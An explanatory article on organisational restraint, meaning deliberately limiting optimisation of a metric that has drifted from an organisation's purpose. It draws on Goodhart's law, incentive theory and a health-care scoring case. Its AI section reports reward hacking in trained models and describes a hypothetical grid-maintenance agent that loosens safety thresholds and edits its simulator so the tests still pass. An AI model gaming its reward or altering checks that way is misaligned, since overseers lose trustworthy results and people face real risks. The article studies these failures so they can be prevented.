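# Organisational restraint: limiting automated optimisation when a metric diverges from an organisation's purpose

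## What organisational restraint is

Organisational restraint is an organisation's deliberate decision to push a measurable target less hard than it could, to protect the purpose the target stands for. A software company might drop a product change that raised its usage figures but served the people who tried it less well. A hospital might keep some of its work free of software assistance so that its doctors stay in practice. The question of restraint comes up wherever organisations let software, or managers guided by counts, improve a number day after day.

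"Organisational restraint" is not a standard term. People in AI labs, technology firms, medicine, research funding and open-source software have met the problem it addresses, but they describe it in different words. Frimpong (2026), in *Not All That Can Be Automated Should Be Automated*, calls a neighbouring idea "strategic minimalism" and sorts organisations by how intensively they automate and how much human judgement they keep. The scheme is purely theoretical and draws on existing work on limited rationality, virtue ethics and frugal innovation. *When Not to Automate* (2026) offers a protocol for "human preservation". Both papers deal with how much work to hand to machines, whereas organisational restraint is about how far to optimise a metric. An organisation can optimise a metric too far without using machines, for example by ranking its staff on a count.

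### A helpline and its call times

Suppose a charity runs a telephone helpline for tenants in trouble with their landlords. Its *core purpose*, meaning what the organisation exists to achieve according to its charter, mission or users, is to get callers' housing problems solved. This is hard to measure, because it may take months to learn whether a caller kept the flat, and many callers never report back. The phone system already records the length of each call to the second, and shorter calls mean shorter queues, so the managers adopt average call length as a *proxy metric*, a measurable number used in place of a purpose that is hard to measure.

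They then buy software that adjusts the phone menus, the routing and the advisers' on-screen scripts every night and keeps the changes that shortened calls. This is *automated optimisation*, meaning any process that repeatedly adjusts a system, or people's work, to improve a metric with little human judgement at each step. A supervisor who ranks advisers by call length every Friday and leaves them to change how they work in response runs the same kind of process without software.

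For a few months, the software removes duplicate questions and misdirected transfers, the average call falls from twelve minutes to nine, and more tenants get through. Once these are gone, the only way left to shorten a call is to do less in it. The scripts start sending callers to a web page. The average falls to six minutes, and the same tenants ring again the following week or give up.

This is *divergence*, in which the metric improves while the purpose it stands for does not, or gets worse. Part of it may be *gaming*, which means raising the metric by actions that do nothing for the purpose, as when an adviser hangs up on a caller and picks up the repeat call as a new one. Divergence can also happen when every adviser follows the script in good faith. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a proposal for building an organisation's aims into its AI systems, calls divergence "objective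 drift" and traces it to an early stage of a project. By the time many AI projects begin, someone has already fixed the objective, the boundary of the task and the variable to predict, and the wider purpose is no longer being considered.

The helpline is also losing some of its most experienced advisers. They take the hard calls about eviction hearings, which last forty minutes, so on the dashboard they look like the worst performers. New recruits learn little beyond the script. The charity is losing a *capability*, which is a skill, body of knowledge, relationship of trust or spare capacity that it needs to serve its purpose. *Erosion* is the gradual loss of a capability as a side effect of optimisation.

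Divergence and erosion are worth distinguishing because they show up differently and take different amounts of time to reverse. A manager who rings back a sample of callers after a month will find the divergence but could miss the erosion completely. If one call in fifty is hard, the average caller may be doing fine, or even better than before, while the last person who knows how to stop an eviction works out her notice. If the charity switches the software off, calls get longer the next morning, but this does not immediately bring back the advisers who have left.

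*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) models how human review erodes in an organisation. It defines institutional cost as a weighted sum of human review effort and the volume of AI-handled work, plus the cost of delay. Once AI makes routine work cheaper and faster, an organisation that minimises this sum removes human review from routine tasks and then from less routine ones, "in small, individually reasonable steps". Managers then cut staff, procedures for exceptions fall out of use, and other tools come to depend on machine-made inputs, so the change becomes harder to reverse even if the first decision was provisional. The model is not backed by measurements, but the pattern is familiar from organisations that don't use AI. In an interview for SAP's *Stop metrics mania*, the historian Jerry Muller gave the example of charities judged by how little they spend on administration.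 Muller argued that low overhead deprives them of the trained staff and working offices they need to do the job.

### Where the idea comes from

The best-known precursor of organisational restraint is *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once someone makes it a target. Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, found that the amount of money held in the British economy followed incomes and interest rates quite predictably. The Bank used this finding as one argument for scrapping its direct limits on bank lending, because a stable relationship would let it control the money supply through interest rates alone. It removed the limits in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 the broad measure of money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than this relationship implied.

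Popular accounts tend to omit that the narrower measure of money continued to behave well, as Goodhart recalls in his memoir, *Whither Now?* (1997). Across most developed countries, the estimate that failed worst was almost always the one for the central bank's preferred indicator. Goodhart made this observation in a joking footnote for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the original wording, which says that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once pressure is put on it for control.

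That is thin evidence for a law. It rests on a few turbulent years, and economists disputed the cause. Critics blamed lax monetary policy. Goodhart attributed much of what happened to the new rules, under which banks competed so fiercely for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, had reached a similar conclusion about social statistics. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits Campbell and Goodhart with noticing the problem independently, Campbell first. Campbell's law holds that the more a social indicator is used to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The last claim goes further than Goodhart's law because it includes damage to the thing measured as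 well as to the measurement. In one of Campbell's examples, a teaching experiment in Texarkana, outside contractors were paid according to pupils' gains on a test and taught the answers to specific items on it. In another, people in Chicago trusted the census more than the vote count, although the vote count had far more safeguards. Campbell's explanation was that votes decided jobs, money and power, while politicians had until recently made no use of the census. He admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal.

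*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 article, gives the example of an insurance company that wanted to pay surgical claims accurately and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when they were paid too little but mostly kept quiet when they were paid too much, so new staff soon learned an informal rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!" Kerr lists managers' fascination with "objective" criteria as one cause of such problems, arguing that simple numerical standards can work in the highly predictable parts of an organisation but tend to displace its goals elsewhere.

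Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can then be sensible. They have a point, so a gap between what an organisation rewards and what it wants is a reason to look for divergence but does not prove it. Someone still has to check whether the organisation's purpose is being served.

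The most quoted version came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote about the audit of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997). "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," she wrote, passing on a formulation by Keith Hoskin, a scholar of accountability. It is better phrased than Goodhart's version but makes a cruder claim, because it omits the word "tend" and any mention of pressure. Manheim and Garrabrant bring pressure back into the definition. For them, a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and how much it matters depends on how powerful the optimisation is. If that is right, an organisation can keep a useful metric and optimise for it less strongly.

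### The forms it takes

Organisations have several ways of pushing less. At the helpline they would look like this:

- Lowering or removing a target. The charity tells the software to stop at nine minutes, or takes call length out of staff appraisals. It can go on recording the figure. Muller's complaint is about metrics that managers use to reward and punish, and he has no quarrel with using them for diagnosis.
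- Stopping a launch. A new script cuts another minute in trials, the supervisors listen to the recordings and do not like what they hear, and the charity shelves the script despite the numbers.
- Limiting automated volume. The software can draft follow-up letters much faster than advisers can check them, so the charity caps the number of drafts per day at what the advisers can properly read.
- Reserving a measure. Every month someone rings back fifty callers and asks whether the problem went away. The charity keeps the answer out of everybody's targets and out of the data the software learns from. A *reserved measure* of this kind stays useful as a check for the reason Campbell gave for trusting the census: nobody gains by bending it.
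- Keeping some work unassisted. Advisers take one shift a week without the scripts, so that they still know how to run a call when the script has no answer.

Lowering a target and stopping a launch mainly guard against divergence. Unassisted work guards against erosion. A cap on volume does too, because the time and attention of the people who check things is a capability. A reserved measure doesn't prevent either problem by itself, but the charity can use it to see when one of the other steps is due.

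### What it is easily confused with

Restraint requires that an organisation could optimise a metric harder and has decided not to, for the sake of its purpose. A helpline that has no call-shortening software only because it cannot afford any is a late adopter, though from outside it may look the same as a restrained one. If it received a grant, it would buy the software and use it to shorten calls as much as possible.

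A legal ban leaves the organisation no choice. If a regulator forbids software to end calls, every helpline has to comply, including those whose managers disagree with the rule. Callers may benefit just as much as if the helpline had chosen the limit itself. But a ban covers only the conduct its drafters anticipated, and the organisation still has to decide how far to optimise everything else.

Restraint is harder to distinguish from choosing a better metric, partly because a better metric is often the right first step. The charity could drop call length and score itself on problems solved within thirty days. Manheim's work on metric design takes this approach, with techniques such as keeping a metric secret, randomising it or spreading the weight over several measures. So does Kerr's remedy of making formal rewards match the behaviour that managers want. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008)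 objects that much subsequent research on accounting and control reduced this advice to incentive pay, as if measuring and paying for a behaviour were enough to get it.

Redesigning the metric cannot remove the problem entirely. Manheim and Garrabrant show that selecting hard on any inexact metric also selects for the metric's errors, so the score and the goal diverge at the extreme, however good the metric is. Counting problems solved within thirty days would probably serve tenants much better than measuring call length, but optimising that count without limit would lead the helpline to prefer callers whose problems take less than thirty days to solve.

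### Why it counts as a safety practice

Developers train many AI models through a process structured like the helpline's software. The model produces an answer, an automatic scorer gives it a number called a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to increase that reward. The reward is a proxy for what the developers want. When a model gets a high reward without doing what they want, AI researchers call it *reward hacking*.

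*Better Call Reward* (2026) gives a clear example of a metric diverging from its purpose. The experimenters trained a model for legal reasoning with a proxy reward for surface features of legal prose, including citations and legalese, and logged a separate "true" reward alongside it. Over about 15,000 scorings, the proxy rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward fluctuated around zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. The paper does not claim that the model got worse, only that the two rewards stopped moving together. Anyone watching only the proxy would have thought training was going very well.

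The order of events can also match the helpline's. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), high proxy reward correlates with real quality early in training. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards outputs that were rare in the scorer's training data, where the score depends mostly on superficial signs of quality.

An adviser protecting her job and a program following a numerical signal have the same problem in one respect. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports their shared finding that the gap between proxy and quality widens with pressure and is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimiser intends. A more capable optimiser does not close the gap either. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisited a set of small test worlds in which the visible reward leaves out a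 hidden safety objective. Without any training on the task, leading models scored well on the visible reward and poorly on the hidden objective. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error to raise its reward, did not correct the failure.

The people who decide how long to train a model against a reward, and whether to release it, also rely on metrics. Both the model's reward and the user figures used to justify its release can therefore diverge from the company's purpose, as happened with a ChatGPT update that OpenAI launched in April 2025 and soon withdrew. The comparison between models and organisations is weaker for erosion. A lab that has over-trained a model can usually go back to an earlier saved copy, but it has no such way to restore the staff who used to check the model's work by hand.

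## Why pushing harder on a metric can do harm

The helpline's software did some good for its first few months, then did harm while optimising the same metric. Any account of why optimisation does harm must therefore also explain why it so often helps at first, and how an organisation can move from benefit to harm while its dashboard shows steady progress.

### Four ways to lose the goal

Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart effects into four mechanisms, which often occur together.

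*Regressional* Goodhart is the problem that selecting on an inexact metric also selects for its errors. If the charity promotes the adviser with the highest satisfaction score among forty advisers, she is probably good at her job, but she probably also had callers who were easier than usual to satisfy, and her score will probably be lower next year.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the metric outside the range in which people observed its link to the goal. Sometimes the link was always a simplification, like a straight line drawn through a gentle curve, and sometimes different rules apply at the extreme, as with a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. At the helpline, shortening calls from twelve minutes to nine did reduce wasted time, but the managers had no experience of six-minute calls until the software produced them.

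*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the organisation's own action breaks the link between the metric and its goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who puts windmills where the wind is strong, and builds so many that they slow the wind. Similarly, a software firm might correctly observe that customers who finish its tutorial stay longer, and make the tutorial compulsory. Completion then rises to 100 per cent, and the firm can no longer use it to identify keen customers, even if its original data were perfect.

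*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. The standard example, which may be a legend, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. The adviser who hangs up and takes the repeat call as a new one does the same thing. It can also happen without a bounty, as when a supplier learns that a hospital compares bids on unit price, so it lowers the price and raises the delivery fee.

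Only the adversarial mechanism requires someone to work against the organisation's aims, so managers who treat all divergence as gaming will often look for a culprit who doesn't exist. The mechanisms also differ in how much harm they do. Regressional error alone is a weak reason for restraint, as a small calculation shows.

### Picking the best of a hundred

Suppose a firm has 100 versions of a web page and will launch the one that scores highest on a metric. Each version's true value is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The metric equals that value plus an independent error drawn from the same distribution, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring page scores about 3.55 on average. Because value and error contribute equally to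 the variation in scores, the page's true value is on average half its score, or about 1.77.

A manager who promised the board 3.55 will disappoint them, but the launch was still the right decision, because a page picked at random would have been worth 0 on average. A firm with perfect knowledge would have got 2.51. Choosing from more versions also keeps helping. With 10,000 versions, the winner scores about 5.45 and is worth about 2.72, so the firm is better off even though the gap between score and value has grown. A widening gap is therefore not enough to show that optimisation has become harmful.

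This reassuring result depends on errors following a bell curve, under which very large errors almost never happen. Errors are *heavy-tailed* when huge ones are uncommon but far more frequent than under a bell curve. As a crude illustration, suppose that one page in a thousand also has a tracking fault that adds 50 points to its score. Among 10 versions, the fault hardly ever appears, and the winner is worth about 1.08. Among 100 versions, the winner is worth about 1.61. Among 1,000, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one page is faulty, and a faulty page always wins, so testing ten times as many versions lowers the winner's average value to about 0.97.

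*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) summarises recent mathematical work that sorts such cases by comparing the tails of the value and the error. If the value has the heavier tail, optimisation stays useful. As the error's tail gets heavier relative to the value's, the correlation between metric and value among the top scorers falls to zero and can then turn negative. When the correlation is negative, which the paper calls the strong Goodhart regime, further optimisation lowers the expected value, sometimes without limit. The proofs cover only particular families of distributions, so the ordering is a good guide but not a general law.

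Errors that come from many small causes added together, such as the moods of people answering a survey, tend to follow a bell curve. Fraud, automated traffic and tracking faults can produce single errors large enough to outweigh everything else, so the more spectacular a result is, the more reason an organisation has to check it before acting on it.

If a metric's errors have nothing to do with value, picking the highest-scoring option cannot be worse on average than picking at random, because a better option is always at least as likely to score highest as a worse one. Optimisation can do worse than chance only if high scores come at the expense of what the organisation wants.

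### Ten hours of work

That happens easily when people have a fixed amount of time. Suppose an adviser divides a ten-hour day between measured work *m*, such as answering calls, and unmeasured work *u*, such as writing to landlords and helping new recruits. Suppose also that the day's value is √(*mu*), so a day that lacks either kind of work is worth nothing.

| Measured hours (*m*) | Unmeasured hours (*u*) | Value of the day |
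|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | about 1 |

Raising *m* from 2 to 5 is good management, because the adviser was spending too little time on calls. Raising it from 5 to 8 undoes the gain, leaving the value where it started even though the metric has quadrupled. This happens without any measurement error or cheating.

The harm also accelerates. Going from 5 hours to 8 reduces value by one unit, and going from 8 to 9.9 reduces it by three, because unmeasured work becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer. Even if last quarter's push did little harm, another of the same size could do a lot.

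The philosopher Sven Neth examines a general version of this problem in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), using a model that the AI researchers Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020. In this model, true value depends on several features of the world, resources are limited, and the proxy leaves some features out. If an optimiser maximises the proxy, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible level. This happens because, as long as an omitted feature is above its minimum, the optimiser can raise the proxy further by moving resources from that feature to a measured one.

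Whether this makes things worse depends on the starting point. In Neth's example the features are happiness *x* and beauty *y*, the value is *x* + *y*, and limited resources mean that 2^*x* + 2^*y* cannot exceed 20. Maximising happiness alone leaves no beauty and a total value of about 4.25. That is a large loss for a world that began with 3 of each, worth 6, but a slight gain for one that began with 2 of each, worth 4.

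Maximising a proxy eventually leaves true value below where it started if a condition Neth calls "Actual Balance" holds. The condition is that some feature the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum would be worse than the current one. A reasonably well-run organisation probably meets this condition, but one in bad enough shape may gain even from a crude target. The theorem does not cover how soon the decline begins.

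In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton reported this rise and fall in reinforcement learning against a simplified reward model. Neth cites their over-optimisation curves as a more realistic case of the pattern.

### How strongly to reward the measured part

If a manager can observe only part of the work, she has to decide how strongly to reward that part. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out an answer for pay. Their main example is a teacher who teaches basic skills, which show up in test scores, and higher-order thinking, which does not. The teacher puts effort *t*₁ into the measured task and *t*₂ into the unmeasured one. The employer sees only *t*₁ plus some noise, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each unit of the result. Provided the teacher does some of both tasks, the best bonus rate is

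α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² · (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of an extra unit of effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly extra effort on each task becomes more burdensome for the teacher, and C₁₂ is the extra burden that work on one task adds to the other. The teacher's dislike of risk is r, and the variance of the measurement noise is σ².

The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. The numerator is the value of extra measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. The denominator reduces the bonus when the measure is noisy, because noise makes the teacher's income uncertain and the employer has to pay her more to accept that risk.

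Suppose an extra unit of basic-skills teaching is worth 10 and an extra unit of higher-order teaching is worth 20. If each unit of basic-skills teaching displaces a quarter of a unit of higher-order teaching, the numerator of the bonus formula is 10 − 5 = 5 and a bonus makes sense. If it displaces half a unit, the numerator is 10 − 10 = 0 and the best bonus is zero, even if the test is perfectly accurate and basic skills are worth having. With still more displacement, the formula gives a negative bonus, which is a penalty for good scores. Teachers could escape the penalty by letting scores drop, so in practice the employer would do best with no incentive. If the two tasks make each other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best bonus goes up.

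The best incentive can also be zero because all the tasks draw on the same pool of attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a home renovator whose client can measure punctuality but not care or courtesy. If the job is worthless without care, any bonus for punctuality draws all of the renovator's attention away from care, and a fixed fee is best even for a renovator who doesn't mind risk. This assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as the client asks. The result fits the observation that home renovation contracts rarely include incentives for finishing on time. Such incentives are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality more easily.

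A similar argument applies to the erosion of a business's long-term value. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that fast-food franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of their sales revenue, while the managers of company-owned restaurants in the same chains typically received no explicit incentive on sales or profit. Franchisees own the long-term value of the business, so a strong short-term incentive does not tempt them to run it down. Salaried managers would bear little of that loss. This pattern is consistent with the model but not a test of it, since the two kinds of restaurant may differ in other ways. Still, the staff of most organisations are in the salaried managers' position, because they use the organisation's skills and reputation without owning them.

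In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) concluded that it is typically best to avoid strong financial incentives inside firms. He pointed to the Wells Fargo managers who sold fake accounts to increase their bonuses.

The model transfers only partly to automated optimisation. Software has no income to put at risk, so noise is no longer a reason to hold back, but displacement still is. Software also lacks the renovator's readiness to do decent work for a fixed fee, so if the objective covers only call length, nothing in the software protects the rest of the call. Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice on dividing work carries over better. They recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, with strong incentives only in the first. A charity could let software optimise the routing of calls, where it can measure most of what matters,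 but not the conversations themselves.

### When the optimiser is very capable

There is only so much a teacher or a renovator can do to raise a number. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask what happens when an AI agent faces hardly any such limits. Their main theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, and never revises it.
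- The proxy scores only outcomes and ignores how the agent reached them. This is what "consequentialist" means in the title.
- The agent knows its environment well enough to find the plan with the highest expected proxy score.
- The true worth of one outcome reveals nothing about the worth of any other outcome, or about which outcomes are within reach.

Marklund and colleagues compare this agent with two others. The first follows an *uninformed policy*, meaning that it acts without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes, as an untrained neural network does. A humanoid robot controlled in this way falls over and stays there. It is useless but fairly safe, because doing serious damage takes skill. The second is a highly competent agent that maximises an arbitrary goal, unrelated to anything people want. It would rearrange the world to suit that goal, and few such arrangements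 would be good for people. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a chosen threshold between these two baselines.

A proxy therefore has to contain enough information about the designer's wishes to raise a competent agent from the arbitrary-goal baseline to the safety threshold. The theorem gives a minimum for this information, in bits, as the product of two factors. One measures the statistical distance between the threshold and the arbitrary-goal baseline, and grows as safe outcomes get rarer. The other is 1 divided by the *attainability* of outcomes, the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried. Low attainability raises the requirement because describing one good outcome doesn't help if that outcome turns out to be impossible, so the proxy has to rank good alternatives for all the situations the agent might face. If the proxy contains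 too little information, the competent agent falls below the threshold, and the designer would have been better off with the robot on the floor.

In one example, an electricity company has an agent maintain the code that runs its grid. The proxy combines the number of outages with the results of periodic simulation tests. An agent acting at random would struggle to get a single code change accepted, but a capable agent finds that most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. It loosens the thresholds and then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. Both metrics look excellent, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout has gone up. The company could forbid either trick once someone had thought of it, but it cannot list every such trick in advance.

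The minimum set by the theorem depends heavily on the numbers. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the arbitrary-goal baseline is about 0.01, and the agent could attain any given outcome with a probability of one in a million. The minimum is then about 2.3 million bits, or 300 kilobytes, which is less than a typical photograph. The requirement becomes prohibitive if safe outcomes are astronomically rare or if any particular outcome is far harder to reach. As an illustration for the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest terabytes for each outcome and millions or billions of outcomes, though nobody has measured these figures.

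Their other main result concerns a limited agent, which maximises the proxy score, weighted by a number λ, minus a penalty for departing from the best uninformed behaviour. They describe λ as optimisation pressure. When λ is close to zero, the agent behaves almost as if it knew nothing, and when λ is very large, it pursues the proxy almost without restriction. However few bits the designer can communicate, some proxy and some level of pressure will let the agent beat the uninformed policy, provided that some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". The law does not guarantee that a given proxy has such a level, or show how to find one. In practice, AI developers limit pressure by keeping a model close to an earlier version of itself or by stopping training early.

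Most companies violate all four assumptions to some degree. Managers revise their targets, and Marklund and colleagues expect continual revision to help, although their theory does not cover it. Laws, professional codes and internal procedures forbid many ways of hitting a target, whatever their outcome. No optimiser in a company has complete information about its environment, and an A/B testing system has information only about the versions someone has given it. The worth of one outcome is also good evidence about the worth of similar ones. For example, a manager who finds out that a tenant was evicted after a six-minute call learns something about other six-minute calls. A second theorem allows for groups of outcomes with the same worth, but the groups must still be independent of each other.

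The theorem therefore does not show that a company with an aggressive sales target is heading for catastrophe, but some parts of a company come closer to its assumptions than others. Software that adjusts scripts every night makes about ninety adjustments against a fixed proxy between quarterly reviews. Staff who know exactly how the dashboard counts calls have detailed knowledge of the small environment that affects their score. A company also moves closer to the assumptions whenever it replaces an optimiser with a more capable one, so an unchanged target that caused no trouble for years can become harmful after an upgrade.

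Maier and colleagues doubt that anyone can determine beforehand how hard to optimise a proxy. To find the point where optimisation becomes harmful, developers would need to know how the proxy's errors behave at the extreme. That would require a mathematical statement of the true goal, which would make the proxy unnecessary. Training adds further errors because models have limited capacity, data are only a sample and computing time is limited. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers of general-purpose AI should set a limit on optimisation in advance, either by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin or by restricting what the model can represent.

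They argue that the strong Goodhart regime is a plausible default for such systems, but they cannot prove it because the distributions in question are unknown. This also makes it hard to choose the limit, since a margin before an unknown point may turn out to be too narrow or far too wide.

Neth considers a more relaxed policy called "chill optimization". The organisation optimises its best available proxy while things seem to be improving, stops when they get worse, then looks for a better proxy and starts again. It only has to notice whether true value is rising or falling, not measure it. Neth admits that even this can be difficult, because the effects may be delayed and a decline may have some other cause.

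The charity can wait for evidence of divergence, because it can restore an old script within weeks. But it may not see evidence of erosion until after the experienced advisers have left, so a limit set in advance protects better against that harm, even if the exact figure is partly a guess.

### What exactly is wrong with a proxy

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen thinks that metrics can damage the values of the people who use them, as well as their results. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes an agent whose values are rich, subtle or still forming, and who works in a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number. *Value capture* happens when that version comes to dominate the agent's reasoning without being adapted to the agent's circumstances.

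Nguyen's main case comes from research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder on *US News and World Report*'s rankings of American law schools. Before the rankings, different schools had different missions, such as legal research or serving poor communities nearby. Once the rankings began, schools that kept to an unusual mission fell in them and lost donations and student interest, and most eventually gave up that mission. Nguyen accepts that the administrators may simply have been responding to incentives. The students are the clearer case of capture, because many stopped asking what they wanted from a legal education and aimed for the highest-ranked school that would take them.

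Whole organisations can also be captured by a metric, even without rewards. The United Nations published its Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, with a long report explaining how much the ranking oversimplified. Governments largely ignored the report and became very invested in their rank, although no concrete reward depended on it. If Nguyen is right about such cases, removing a bonus may not stop an organisation from pursuing the metric it was tied to.

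Nguyen thinks a better metric wouldn't solve the problem either. Large institutions need numbers that people in distant offices can compare and add up without local knowledge, and making numbers portable in this way removes local detail. Nguyen borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter. People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller where the soil was fertile, and only people who knew the area could say how big it was. An acre is the same size everywhere, which makes it useful to a central administration, but it doesn't measure how many people the land can feed.

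Nguyen does not object to proxies that remain under control. Someone can aim for a daily step count, ask after a few months whether it has made them healthier, and drop it if not. Capture can be hard to spot because the official values may stay the same while a metric determines how they are applied, which Nguyen calls *application capture*. For example, a university department may sincerely say that it cares about curiosity and still make every decision by student evaluation scores.

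Neth agrees that something goes wrong in these cases but does not think distortion explains it. Every proxy by definition leaves out part of what people value, and the simplification is often worth it because nobody can act on everything they value. Neth argues that value capture is often bad because, when people maximise a proxy for long enough, the things it omits fall to their minimum. "Using proxies might be okay if you don't optimize too hard," Neth writes.

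Neth and Nguyen would disagree most about a captured organisation whose metric still tracks its purpose. Neth would see no harm yet, while Nguyen would say the organisation has already stopped adjusting its aims to its own circumstances. Their disagreement is limited, though, because Nguyen defends such adjustment largely on the grounds that it produces values that serve people better, and grants that capture is sometimes worth accepting for the sake of efficiency.

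Neth's remedy is to stop when things get worse, which requires people who judge whether they are getting worse by some standard other than the metric. On Nguyen's account, nobody in a captured organisation does this any more. A useful sign that an organisation still controls a metric is that it can name occasions when it changed or overrode the metric to serve its purpose.

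## Checking whether a metric still tracks the purpose

To override a metric at the right time, an organisation has to find out that the metric has gone wrong, and it cannot learn this from the metric. A check has four steps:

1. Write down the purpose, what the metric leaves out, and who would notice if the two came apart.
2. Compare the metric with an independent measure of the purpose.
3. Run some tests long enough for slow effects to show.
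4. Keep at least one measure reserved.

An organisation needs to write down what its metric omits before testing the metric, because otherwise it doesn't know what to compare it with. Even a year-long test can't show whether the metric still tracks the purpose if it records only the metric. Signs of gaming in the metric's own data, such as results bunching just above a quota, are a reason to start checking at once.

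### Write down what the metric leaves out

For the helpline, the first step is for the charity to write one page stating its purpose and noting what call length doesn't measure, which is whether the tenant's problem was solved, whether the caller had to ring again, and how much time experienced advisers spend teaching new ones. Tenants, advisers, and the local law centre that sees evictions the helpline didn't prevent would notice a gap between call length and that purpose. If none of them ever speaks to the managers who read the dashboard, that is the first problem, and the charity can identify it without collecting any data.

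In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) argues that such channels tend to close as organisations digitise, because software that sorts, summarises and drafts can absorb a failure before anyone outside sees it. Niu compares this to the Tang court in China, where palace eunuchs began as messengers and ended up deciding which reports reached the emperor first. Niu also found that, between 2016 and 2024, countries with more capable and more digital administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures. This is weak support, since well-run states may simply have fewer failures. But if the helpline's software also writes the weekly summary of complaints, a manager who reads that summary is not checking the software independently.

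American health care offers a well-documented example of a proxy whose omissions went unexamined. Large health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing attention and appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial software to score patients and identify those with the greatest need. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used tools and found that its score was a prediction of each patient's costs the following year.

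Cost was a reasonable choice of metric because sick people generally use more care, insurers already record every bill, and the programmes are partly meant to save money. But a list of what cost leaves out would have included untreated illness.

The researchers obtained the scores, bills and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at an academic hospital for 2013 to 2015. They compared Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, the cut-off above which the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Measurements of blood pressure, blood sugar, cholesterol, kidney function and anaemia also showed the Black patients were sicker.

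The software predicted patients' costs with almost no racial bias. Among the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so even a perfect prediction of cost would have understated their need. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this gap to barriers such as transport and working hours, to lower trust, and to the way doctors treat Black patients. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

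They also trained three new models on the same data with the same method, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs (%) | Share of all active chronic conditions (%) | Black patients in the group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5 | 10.5 | 14.1 |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2 | 13.0 | 21.0 |
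| Active chronic conditions | 12.1 | 14.8 | 26.7 |

These models are hard to tell apart by general accuracy, yet the last selects nearly twice as many Black patients as the first.

Reviewers who start from a score are a weak check on it, and in this case human review did little to correct the problem. Doctors saw the records of everyone above the 55th percentile and could use their own judgement. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores.

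The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, its Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than its White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They later developed a better target for a future version of the software.

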